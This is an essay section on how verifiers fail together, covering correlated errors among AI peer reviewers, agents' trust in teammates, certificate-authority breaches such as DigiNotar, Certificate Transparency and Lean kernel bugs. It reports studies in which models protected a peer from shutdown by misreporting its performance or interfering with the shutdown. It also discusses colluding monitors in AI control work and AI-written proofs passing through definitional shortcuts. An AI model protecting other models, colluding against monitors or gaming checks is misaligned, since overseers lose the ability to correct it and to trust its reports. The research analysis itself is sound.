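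Shared errors can also make several verifiers reject the same good cases. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interview a quarter of the applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants, about 20% got none. Some of that agreement is justified because some applicants don't fit the job, but when one employer's model misjudges an applicant, the other employers are likely to reject that applicant too.

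### Eight AI reviewers and nine AI adjudicators

Peer review is closer to an overseer's real task than answering multiple-choice questions, because reviewers must find weaknesses that nobody has listed for them. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, and compared their reviews with the original human ones.

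Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as other humans' scores did. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. But in the study by Wei and colleagues, eight AI reviewers together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans', and as a group they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

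A simple formula shows how correlation can have this effect. If every reviewer is equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, the average score from *n* reviewers is as accurate as the average from this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of 0.3, eight reviewers are worth 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3.

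The researchers also had nine AI adjudicators read the reviews and decide whether to accept each paper. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes one paper that all nine recommended accepting after reading the AI reviews, although the conference had rejected it. When they read the human reviews instead, most recommended rejecting it. Across all the papers, the nine unanimously contradicted the conference's decision 11.2% of the time with AI reviews and 5.8% of the time with human ones.

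Those figures probably exaggerate how much worse the AI reviews were, because the conferences had based their decisions on the same human reviews, which made it easier for anyone reading them to reach the same result. A conference's decision is also an imperfect measure of a paper's merit. When the NIPS machine-learning conference sent some papers to two separate committees in 2014, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. The nine adjudicators may have been right about the rejected paper, but their unanimity still shouldn't be treated as nine separate reasons to accept it, because all nine had read the same reviews.

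Discussion didn't correct the shared errors. When the AI reviewers read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. Someone who later saw only the final scores could mistake the agreement for growing confidence.

Adding a human reviewer may not restore independence if that person also uses AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned some papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning to a stricter or looser policy on reviewers' use of AI. A detection tool classified only 52% of reviews as human-written under the stricter policy and 37% under the looser one. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in both content and wording, though it does not establish how much of the change AI caused.

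### When agents stop checking a teammate

A verifier may also come to trust the system it is supposed to check. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a game in which four agents must put together a four-part password, and each knows only its own part. An agent can pay a coin to check someone else's part, or submit a password that includes parts it hasn't checked. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it. If nobody submits a password in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents used the model under test, and the fourth followed a script.

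Chen had each model play a series of games and compared it with a version that could not remember earlier games. When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models made about 60% to 85% fewer checks if they could remember its record. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 2.8 checks per game to 0.4. Two smaller models cut their checks only slightly or not at all. These figures include checks on other copies of the model, so they measure trust in the whole team as well as in the scripted teammate.

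Checking increased again after failures. When the teammate gave wrong answers in the fourth and fifth games, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 checks per game, compared with 1.3 with a perfect teammate and 4.9 for the version without memory. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the teammate that had failed, while the two larger Claude models spread theirs across the team.

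The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. The Claude models watched a teammate much more closely after two consecutive failures at the start than after two failures several games apart, even though the second pattern included a more recent failure. An agent that reacts this way could underestimate the risk from a system that fails regularly but at long intervals.

Chen concludes that constant checking isn't a safe policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most and earned least, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. This result depends on the game's harsh penalty for delay. A developer who waits another hour for a code review seldom faces such a penalty. The scripted teammate also had no goals of its own, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would deal with a system that behaves well to win their trust.

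### Favouring and protecting other models

Similar beliefs can explain much of the apparent favouritism of AI judges, but some experiments suggest that style and authorship matter too. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng trained models to recognise their own writing more reliably. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries, although nobody had told it to favour itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, models also went easier on their own patches without being told to.

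AI reviewers can also favour other models' work. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones, and AI models preferred AI-written descriptions of the same items. It also cites evidence against a general bias. In real peer reviews, AI-assisted reviewers appeared lenient towards AI-assisted papers, but the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for paper quality. A separate study of scientific abstracts found that acceptance did not depend on whether AI had written the text. Measured favouritism therefore depends on the task and on how well researchers control for quality.

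Protecting another model from its overseers would be more serious. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave models tasks in which following instructions would lead to another model's shutdown. Some protected the other model without being told to, for instance by misreporting its performance or interfering with the shutdown. They did it more for a model that had cooperated with them in the past.

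That behaviour was unprompted, but the researchers built artificial scenarios and told the models about their relationship with the other model. A model might have treated the task as a story, or been reluctant to help destroy anything. The experiment is good evidence that a verifier can protect a subject system without a bribe, as the earlier theory suggested. It gives little indication of how often this happens when one model reviews another's code and no model's shutdown is at stake.

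Other researchers have told models to collude, which tests whether defences work but not whether models would collude without being told to. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues used one copy of GPT-4 to write programs and another to look for deliberate faults in them. To simulate hostile systems, they instructed both copies to work against the overseer. A weaker model that the overseer trusted could rewrite the code before the second copy saw it, making secret signals between the copies less reliable. The researchers also checked that the second copy reported faults they had planted. With such precautions, using an untrusted model as the monitor worked better than simpler methods.

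A high rate of collusion in a prompted experiment would therefore not show that models are disposed to collude. A low rate might only mean that the models tested were bad at colluding, and later models may be better at it.

### Remedies for people and for models

Gujarat's remedies worked because auditors cared about fees and future business. Paying an AI verifier from a central pool would have no such effect on the model, though it could still matter to the company that sells it. A company that sells a coding agent and its reviewer together has a commercial reason to avoid a reviewer that constantly rejects the agent's work. An overseer could have someone other than the agent's supplier pick a reviewer at random for each change. This would make it harder for the supplier to select a lenient reviewer, but it wouldn't remove errors that all the available reviewers share.

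Rechecking is easier to apply to AI verifiers. The overseer can send a random sample of accepted changes for closer examination, or mix in changes with known faults, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. Where possible, this second check should not rely on another model's opinion. Running a program on inputs with known answers is closer to measuring emissions inside a chimney than asking a third model to read the code is.

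Nobody has found an equally good remedy for honest errors that verifiers share. Knight and Leveson's students made errors that coincided even though they worked separately. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies on their AI reviewers, including more varied models, reminders of weaknesses the panel had missed and instructions not to conform. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores. Zinner predicted that giving models evidence from different sources would help more than substituting another model, but two tests contradicted this.

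It still makes sense to keep reviewers apart until they have given their verdicts, because this prevents one reviewer's mistake from spreading to the others. It also preserves disagreements, which the overseer can use to decide where to look more closely. But as the students' programs show, separation doesn't prevent reviewers from failing together on cases that everyone finds hard.

Starting a fresh copy of the verifier for every case can hinder collusion, and it also keeps the verifier from relying too heavily on a system that has been reliable so far. In Chen's game, GPT-5.1 made about seven times as many checks without memory as it did when it remembered a reliable teammate. But a verifier without memory also can't give extra attention to a system that has failed before. The overseer could keep each system's record separately and use it to decide which systems need more checks, without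 showing it to the verifier.

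## The record of deployed systems: certificate authorities

Few of those experiments ran long enough to show what overseers do after a verifier fails. Certificate authorities, the companies and agencies that vouch for the identity of websites, have a longer record. They have done this since the 1990s, and billions of people rely on them. Several have failed badly enough that browser makers stopped trusting them and published the reasons.

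### How a browser comes to trust a new site

When someone opens a bank's website for the first time, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor on the network. The bank signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. A verification chain gives the browser reason to believe that the public key is the bank's.

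1. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run a root programme, which decides which root authorities their software will trust. The resulting list, the root store, comes with the browser or the operating system.
2. A root authority signs a certificate for an intermediate authority, which does the daily work of issuing certificates. The root's private key can then stay offline, where it is harder to steal.
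3. The intermediate authority checks that an applicant controls a domain name such as example.com, often by asking the applicant to place a random code on the site. It then signs a certificate that links the name to the applicant's public key.
4. The site sends the browser its own certificate and the intermediate's. The browser checks the signatures back to a root in its store, and checks the name and the expiry date. It also makes the site sign something new, which proves that the site holds the private key.

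The user is the overseer, but the root programme decides on the user's behalf which authorities to trust. It can't watch every authority at work, so it relies heavily on auditors' reports. The authorities hire and pay these auditors, as factories in Gujarat once hired and paid theirs.

A certificate shows only that a key belongs to whoever controls a name. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's name can get a valid certificate for it without any mistake by the issuing authority. Zhou's replay test is similarly narrow, because it checks only whether an AI agent runs the model it declares.

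### Why the weakest authority matters most

By default, the browser accepts a certificate for the bank's name from any authority that leads back to its root store, even if the bank buys its certificates from one carefully chosen authority. An attacker therefore needs to fool or break into only one of these authorities.

Suppose a browser trusts 100 authorities, and each has an independent 1% chance of giving an attacker a false certificate in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is:

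1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An extra verifier helps when all of them must agree, but a certificate needs approval from only one authority, so each extra authority adds risk. A software company creates the same problem if it lets any one of several AI reviewers approve a change.

Site owners can publish a record that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domain, and authorities must check it before issuing. But an intruder who controls an authority's systems can skip that check.

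### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch authority founded in 1998, issued certificates for websites and for government services such as vehicle registration. In November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that its management system for issuing certificates met two European standards. The auditor's certificate was valid for three years, subject to yearly checks. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson pointed to it when asked whether DigiNotar had a current audit at the time of the attack (*Will Mozilla continue to accept audit reports from PriceWaterhouseCoopers?*, Wilson, 2011).

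According to *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's final report on the attack (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and moved from there into the office network. The servers that issued certificates had no direct connection to the internet, but on 1 July the intruder reached them by tunnelling through other compromised machines. The intruder first tried to make a false certificate the next day and first succeeded on 10 July.

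Those servers were in a room protected by a hand scanner, a PIN and a double set of doors. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), found that they all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them. The password was weak, and the public web servers ran outdated software.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware device. Staff activated a key with a smartcard so that the software could sign customers' requests automatically. While the key was active, the software could sign the intruder's requests too, so the intruder didn't need to steal the key.

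It is hard to say how wrong the audit was. The Dutch regulator concluded in September 2011 that DigiNotar was breaking one of the two standards on quite a few points (Frantzen, 2011, *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*), but some of those faults may have arisen after the audit. Either way, the root programmes could learn little from a certificate of compliance about whether someone could guess a password.

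#### What DigiNotar knew in July

DigiNotar had an automatic test that checked the certificates it had issued against its office records, but the test had been out of order. When staff restored it on 19 July, it revealed certificates that nobody had requested. Prins reports that DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates that day, found another 129 on 20 July, and revoked 75 more on 27 July.

Those 332 certificates were fewer than two-thirds of the 531 that Fox-IT eventually identified. The 531 included certificates for Google, Facebook, Skype and the CIA, and 187 in the names of other root authorities. In its final report, Fox-IT called even this list incomplete. The servers kept their logs on their own disks, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so a clean log was no evidence that nothing had happened.

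The firm that regularly tested DigiNotar's security reported on 27 July that the intruder had controlled two of the servers that issued certificates. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had controlled all eight. By the end of July, DigiNotar's staff believed they had contained the attack, and they did not tell Mozilla or the Dutch government about it.

#### Who was exposed, and who noticed

One of the certificates that DigiNotar had missed covered every site under google.com. From 4 August, an attacker used it on a large scale to impersonate Google, mainly to people in Iran. The attacker could probably read victims' email and use their accounts.

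Fox-IT could measure the attack because many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server received requests about the false Google certificate from browsers at 298,140 internet addresses and returned "good" 654,313 times. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and most of the others that Fox-IT sampled came through services that hide a user's location. The number of people affected is uncertain because people can share an address or use several.

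The server gave the wrong answer because it followed the standard of the time, which required it to answer "good" unless a certificate was on the list of revoked ones. Nobody had put this certificate on the list because DigiNotar had no record of issuing it. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to treat any certificate missing from its records as revoked. A code-review pipeline makes the same mistake if it merges every change that no reviewer has rejected.

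An Iranian user exposed the attack on 28 August by posting a warning from Google's Chrome browser on a Google support forum. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the following day. The audit, the security firm and the validity checks had all failed to stop the attack. Chrome's check worked without relying on DigiNotar, but most websites had no such protection.

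#### Why removal was hard

Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar permanently: it had not reported the break-in, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were using them. Mozilla contrasted this with an incident earlier that year at Comodo, a larger authority. Intruders had obtained nine false certificates through Comodo's Italian partners, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Comodo reported the problem immediately, and Mozilla continued to trust it. This difference in treatment gave other authorities a reason to admit their mistakes.

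The Dutch government could not drop DigiNotar so quickly. Its letter to parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), explains that tens of thousands of DigiNotar certificates were in use, many for automatic exchanges between computers. Removing them all at once could have cut those connections. DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) reports that the government asked Microsoft to delay its Windows update by a week. The delay kept Dutch services running, but Dutch Windows users would trust a compromised authority for longer.

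Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch state, because the government's security team believed that the intruder had not reached them. Within days the government withdrew that assessment, and Mozilla ended the exemption. Deleting DigiNotar's root from the browser was not enough, because if another authority had signed DigiNotar's key, the browser could still find a valid chain through that authority. Mozilla (2011) therefore announced in a security advisory that its software would keep DigiNotar's certificates and mark them as distrusted.

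A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Most of its remaining public certificates stayed unrevoked until 1 November.

### Certificate Transparency

The false Google certificate existed for seven weeks before anyone at Google could have known about it. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed after the attack, puts certificates in public logs, where domain owners can look for ones they didn't request. It doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate.

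Before the authority issues a certificate, it submits the certificate's contents to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, usually a day. The authority attaches these timestamps to the certificate. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject public certificates with too few timestamps. Programs called monitors read the logs and alert domain owners to new certificates for their names.

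Logging certificates would only move the problem if everyone had to trust the logs. A log's operator might dishonestly leave out a certificate or delete it later. Certificate Transparency makes both detectable by arranging each log as a Merkle tree.

#### A tree with eight certificates

The tree uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that produce the same string. With eight certificates, the log computes these hashes:

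| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Certificates | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12 = hash(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78 |
| Halves | h1234 = hash(h12, h34) and h5678 = hash(h56, h78) |
| Root | hash(h1234, h5678) |

The log signs the root hash together with the number of certificates and the time. Changing any certificate would change its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

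An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree. For the third certificate, the proof consists of three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. Someone who has the certificate checks the proof as follows:

1. Compute h3 from the certificate itself.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the two match, the certificate is in the log. The checker does not need to see the other seven certificates. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a billion certificates contains about 30 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte.

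A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries. Suppose a monitor saved the root, hash(h1234, h56), when the log had six certificates. The log now has eight, and it supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor combines h1234 with h56 and confirms that this gives the old root. It then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, combines h1234 with h5678, and confirms that this gives the new root. If the log had replaced the third certificate, h1234 would have changed, and no set of hashes it supplied would produce both roots.

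#### What the proofs leave open

A log's operator can still cheat by keeping two trees, showing the victim's browser one that contains a false certificate and everybody else one that doesn't. Each tree would pass inclusion and consistency proofs. People can detect the fraud only by comparing the signed roots they have received. Two different roots for the same number of certificates prove that the operator signed both versions.

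Browsers don't normally request an inclusion proof when they open a site, because that would slow the connection and reveal to the log's operator which sites people visit. They rely on the signed timestamps, which are only promises to add the certificate to the log. Chrome reduces the risk by requiring timestamps from logs with at least two different operators and by checking a small sample of certificates afterwards. To hide a false certificate from the public, an attacker would therefore need the cooperation of an authority and two log operators, or control of their keys.

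If these rules had been in force in 2011, the intruder would have had to publish the false Google certificate before Chrome would accept it. The intruder made the certificate on 10 July and the mass attack began on 4 August, so Google could have had more than three weeks' warning if it had been watching the logs.

### Twelve certificates that nobody acted on

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet company that uses that address for a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Someone impersonating the service could see which sites people look up and send them to the wrong ones. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) quotes Fina's explanation that the certificates were for internal testing and that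 someone had entered the wrong address.

All twelve certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates one of those logs and sells a service that warns customers about certificates for their domains, yet it missed the certificates for its own address for more than 18 months. Its monitoring system didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare also hadn't switched on alerts for all of its domains, because it owned so many that staff could not keep up with manual reviews.

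Cloudflare's staff at first misjudged two direct warnings, which arrived through its programme for disclosing security flaws. On 3 September 2025, Youfu Zhang published a list of the certificates in *Incident Report* and noted that three were still valid (Zhang, 2025). Cloudflare opened its investigation the same day, and by the next morning Fina had revoked them all.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack, though it could not rule this out. The danger was limited because Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android had never included Fina in their root stores. Microsoft had, so some Windows software would have accepted the certificates.

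The discovery also involved luck. Browsers require certificates to appear in the logs, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't. Fina could have left its certificates out of the public logs, and those programs would still have accepted them. The known incidents must therefore be an undercount of unknown size.

### Symantec's partners

DigiNotar failed because of an intruder and Fina because of careless testing. Symantec, once among the largest authorities, let several other organisations issue certificates on its behalf. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) concluded that Symantec had not provided the necessary oversight and had known for some time about security problems at these organisations. They had issued around 30,000 certificates, according to Böck's *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*. That figure covers every certificate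 they issued, not only the false ones.

Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* describes how the arrangement went wrong. Four partners without the required audit could issue extended-validation certificates, for which an authority also verifies the owner's legal identity, and three of them did. Symantec had also given the bank UniCredit its own intermediate authority, which could issue certificates for any domain. UniCredit repeatedly broke the rules, failed to produce an acceptable audit, and issued another certificate after Symantec told it to stop.

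Symantec also extended browsers' trust to a network of authorities belonging to the US government by signing a certificate for the hub that connected them. For several years, browsers would apparently accept any certificate from the network, including those from authorities that nobody had audited. Christianson and Harbison had warned about this kind of hidden reliance in 1997.

Audits of the partners also had gaps. CrossCert, a South Korean partner, drew up the list of issuing authorities for its auditor to examine and left out two that it also used to issue test certificates. Even a flawless auditor could have missed them, because CrossCert had decided what the audit would cover.

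The overseers had also failed to act on warnings. Symantec's 2015 audit reports disclosed that unauthorised employees were able to issue certificates and that audits were missing or invalid for three of five external partners. Mozilla acknowledges that it did not object when it received those reports, and so could not reasonably punish Symantec for their contents alone.

Separately, Symantec's own staff issued test certificates between 2009 and 2015 for domains that other companies owned, including Google's. At least one for www.google.com appeared in the Certificate Transparency logs. Symantec published three versions of its "Final Report" before the full scale of the problem became clear.

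Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, but removing Symantec took much longer because it had so many customers. Authorities whose failure would expose the most people are also those whose sudden removal would break the most sites. The public investigation of Symantec began in January 2017. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome withdrew trust in stages, starting with new certificates and then the older ones most at risk. The last stage came in October 2018, after Symantec had sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert.

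### Entrust and the meaning of small failures

In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest authorities. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. No one had broken in, and Google did not accuse Entrust of helping an attacker. Under Chrome's policy, an authority's value to users must exceed the risk of continuing to trust it.

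Entrust disputed the seriousness of its mistakes. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), it said that it had misinterpreted the industry's requirements, and that its attempt to fix the problem had produced more faulty certificates that did not affect security. But Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, traced persistent problems to 2020.

Google's position is stronger. Serious failures are rare and authorities may hide them, so a root programme that waits for one learns about it only after people have been harmed. Small failures are common enough to show whether an authority investigates its mistakes and keeps its promises. But judging authorities by small failures may reward those that are good at paperwork, and DigiNotar's paperwork was in order until the attack.

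The removal was less disruptive than earlier ones. Chrome continued to accept certificates that Entrust had issued up to 11 November 2024, so that customers could switch when their old ones expired. Chrome took the dates from timestamps signed by the public logs, because Entrust controlled the dates in the certificates and could have backdated them. Mozilla found in 2016 that the Chinese authority WoSign had done this to get around a deadline. Cloudflare noted that Entrust kept selling certificates by arranging for another authority, SSL.com, to issue them.

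### The rules in 2026

The main change since then has been to make certificates expire sooner. Since 15 March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group through which authorities and browser makers set common rules, has limited new certificates to 200 days, down from 398. The limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Shorter validity periods matter because revocation is unreliable. A browser that can't find out whether a certificate has been revoked will often accept it.

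Expiry is a weak defence against a fast attack. DigiNotar's false Google certificate was set to last two years. Under a 47-day limit, it would have expired around 26 August 2011, only three days before DigiNotar revoked it. The intruder could also have issued a new one at any time while still controlling the servers.

Authorities must now also check an applicant's control of a domain from several places on the internet, and refuse the certificate if too many results disagree. An attacker who diverts traffic near one location might fool a single check, but would find it harder to fool checks from different continents. There is good reason to expect these parallel verifiers to fail separately, because the same local diversion doesn't affect them all.

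Browser makers have continued to remove authorities for poor compliance. Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock after 31 July 2025, for reasons similar to those it gave for distrusting Entrust.

Google and Cloudflare are also testing Merkle Tree Certificates, a design in which a site proves its identity with an inclusion proof, which shows that its certificate is in a log. A certificate missing from the log would not work, so browsers would no longer depend on a promise to add it later, but domain owners would still have to read the logs.

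### Applying the record to AI

Certificate Transparency works because domain owners can easily recognise false entries. Google, for example, knows which certificates it requested, so it can spot any others without expert analysis. An evaluator of AI systems could publish a similar log, linking each approval to a hash of the exact model or code it had examined. An overseer could then detect a forged approval, or a system that had changed since the evaluation.

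Such a log would help much less if the evaluator had examined the right system but reached the wrong verdict. A deceptive model's entry would look like a safe model's, and no reader would already know the right answer, as a domain owner does with certificates for its own domain. Researchers could still use the log to choose which approvals to recheck, but each recheck might take as much work as the original evaluation.

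We also cannot use the history of certificate authorities to estimate how often AI verifiers will fail, because it includes only the failures that people noticed. They noticed DigiNotar's because Chrome happened to have a special check for Google's sites. The undercount could be larger for AI reviewers, since a bug they miss has no label comparable to the site name on a false certificate.

Replacing an AI reviewer may also be harder than replacing a certificate authority. Entrust's old certificates expired within about 13 months, but code that a reviewer has approved can stay in use for decades. If the reviewer had only made mistakes, the overseer might stop using it for new changes and recheck the most important old ones. If someone had tampered with the reviewer, as the intruder did with DigiNotar's servers, the overseer would have to treat every change the reviewer had approved since then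 as unreviewed.

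## The record of deployed systems: proof checkers and AI-written proofs

Formal proofs are easier to recheck than an AI reviewer's old approvals, because anyone who has a proof can run it through a second checker. Mathematicians and AI companies now depend on the kernel of one proof assistant, Lean, to check proofs too long for anyone to read. In 2026, people using AI found a series of bugs in that kernel, and Lean's developers responded by releasing checkers that come with their own correctness proofs.

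### How AI-written mathematics came to rest on Lean

To prove a theorem in Lean, a user writes a formal statement and then a proof, often using small programs called tactics to fill in routine steps. Lean expands the result into a proof term, which records every logical step, and passes it to the kernel to check. The kernel should reject any invalid term, whether it comes from a buggy tactic, a careless user or an AI system.

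Lean's designers tried to keep the kernel simple. Carneiro, who is developing a separate checker called lean4lean, writes that periodic news of unsoundness in Rocq, an older proof assistant, influenced them. From the beginning, they advertised simpler foundations and multiple external checkers as reasons Lean would avoid similar problems.

Formal proofs used to take people years. The four-colour theorem, proved in 1976, had no full formal proof until 2005, and formalising the Kepler conjecture took more than a decade (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). AI has removed most of that labour. In September 2026, Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem more than 13 million lines long, and it drew little attention, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A month later, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code.

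Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain why mathematics suits systems that guess. One proof that passes a checker is enough to show that a theorem is provable, no matter how the model found it. But the claim that a program has no exploitable flaw covers every possible input, so no number of passed tests can establish it.

The kernel is a program too, so even if it has checked good-faith proofs correctly for years, it could still accept an invalid one, as the flaw in SpecialJ showed.

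### What the kernel does not check

Even a perfect kernel would check only the formal statement. As Lean's guide to validating proofs warns, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement people intended. A blog post from November 2026, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, therefore sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises them:

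1. Does the formal statement say what the prose says?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

The Xena Project illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake is fairly harmless because no correct kernel would accept a proof of it. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. For example, a theorem about even primes greater than 2 is true whatever it concludes, because there are no such primes. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. These conventions can also lead to mistakes in formal statements, which *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026)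 tries to detect automatically.

Definitions can hide the same mistakes. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. The author considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so the proof is good evidence against that kind of error. But it would not rule out a definition loose enough to include every group, which would make the theorem trivially true.

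Gaps between code and prose are common, and more kernels would not have caught any of the following cases. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. In one paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the code proves a corollary instead. Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, yet thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a group of AI agents in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

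Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on, which helps with the third question. An author can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", which then appears in the list as an extra axiom. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large AI-written formalisation in quantum complexity theory in which the axiom list revealed an omitted proof. The team also used five checks for shortcuts and altered statements. One compares a theorem's assumptions with its conclusion to catch cases where the AI has assumed what it should prove.

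Compiling the code can also be difficult. Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Few overseers could repeat this check without help.

Compiling is also risky, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles and can even redefine what the word "theorem" does. Rute (May 2025) proposed a tool for cases where one person writes the statement and an untrusted agent supplies the proof. Lean's guide now recommends such a tool, comparator, for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-written proofs. Comparator runs the untrusted code in a sandbox, exports the proof as plain data, and checks that it proves the trusted statement, a check that ordinary compilation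 lacks.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda is the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust.

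Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, describes what happened next in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from False, so the proof had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

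The disproof depended on two unrelated missing checks. Lean lets users define a data type in terms of itself, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a type into a simpler one. If the definition passed along an extra piece of type information that the data never used, the translation dropped that piece and the kernel never checked it, so someone could put a badly formed expression there.

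Nanoda did check that spot, but its old version did not verify the name of a structure's type when an expression extracted a field from the structure. The disproof used the spot that Lean's kernel never examined to hold an expression that exploited nanoda's bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's.

Both checkers could fail on the same proof, because a proof's author chooses what to submit and here could combine a bug in one checker with a different bug in the other. Suppose each checker independently has a usable bug 10% of the time, and an attacker can always combine the two bugs. The attacker would then defeat both checkers 1% of the time, and in those cases every attempt would succeed. Many pairs of bugs probably can't be combined so easily. This pair was easy to combine because the kernel did not examine the expression at all.

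Lean4lean failed because its code for these data types was ported from the official kernel and included the same bug. Lean4lean also comes with a partial proof of correctness, but the proof did not yet cover this code. De Moura says that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

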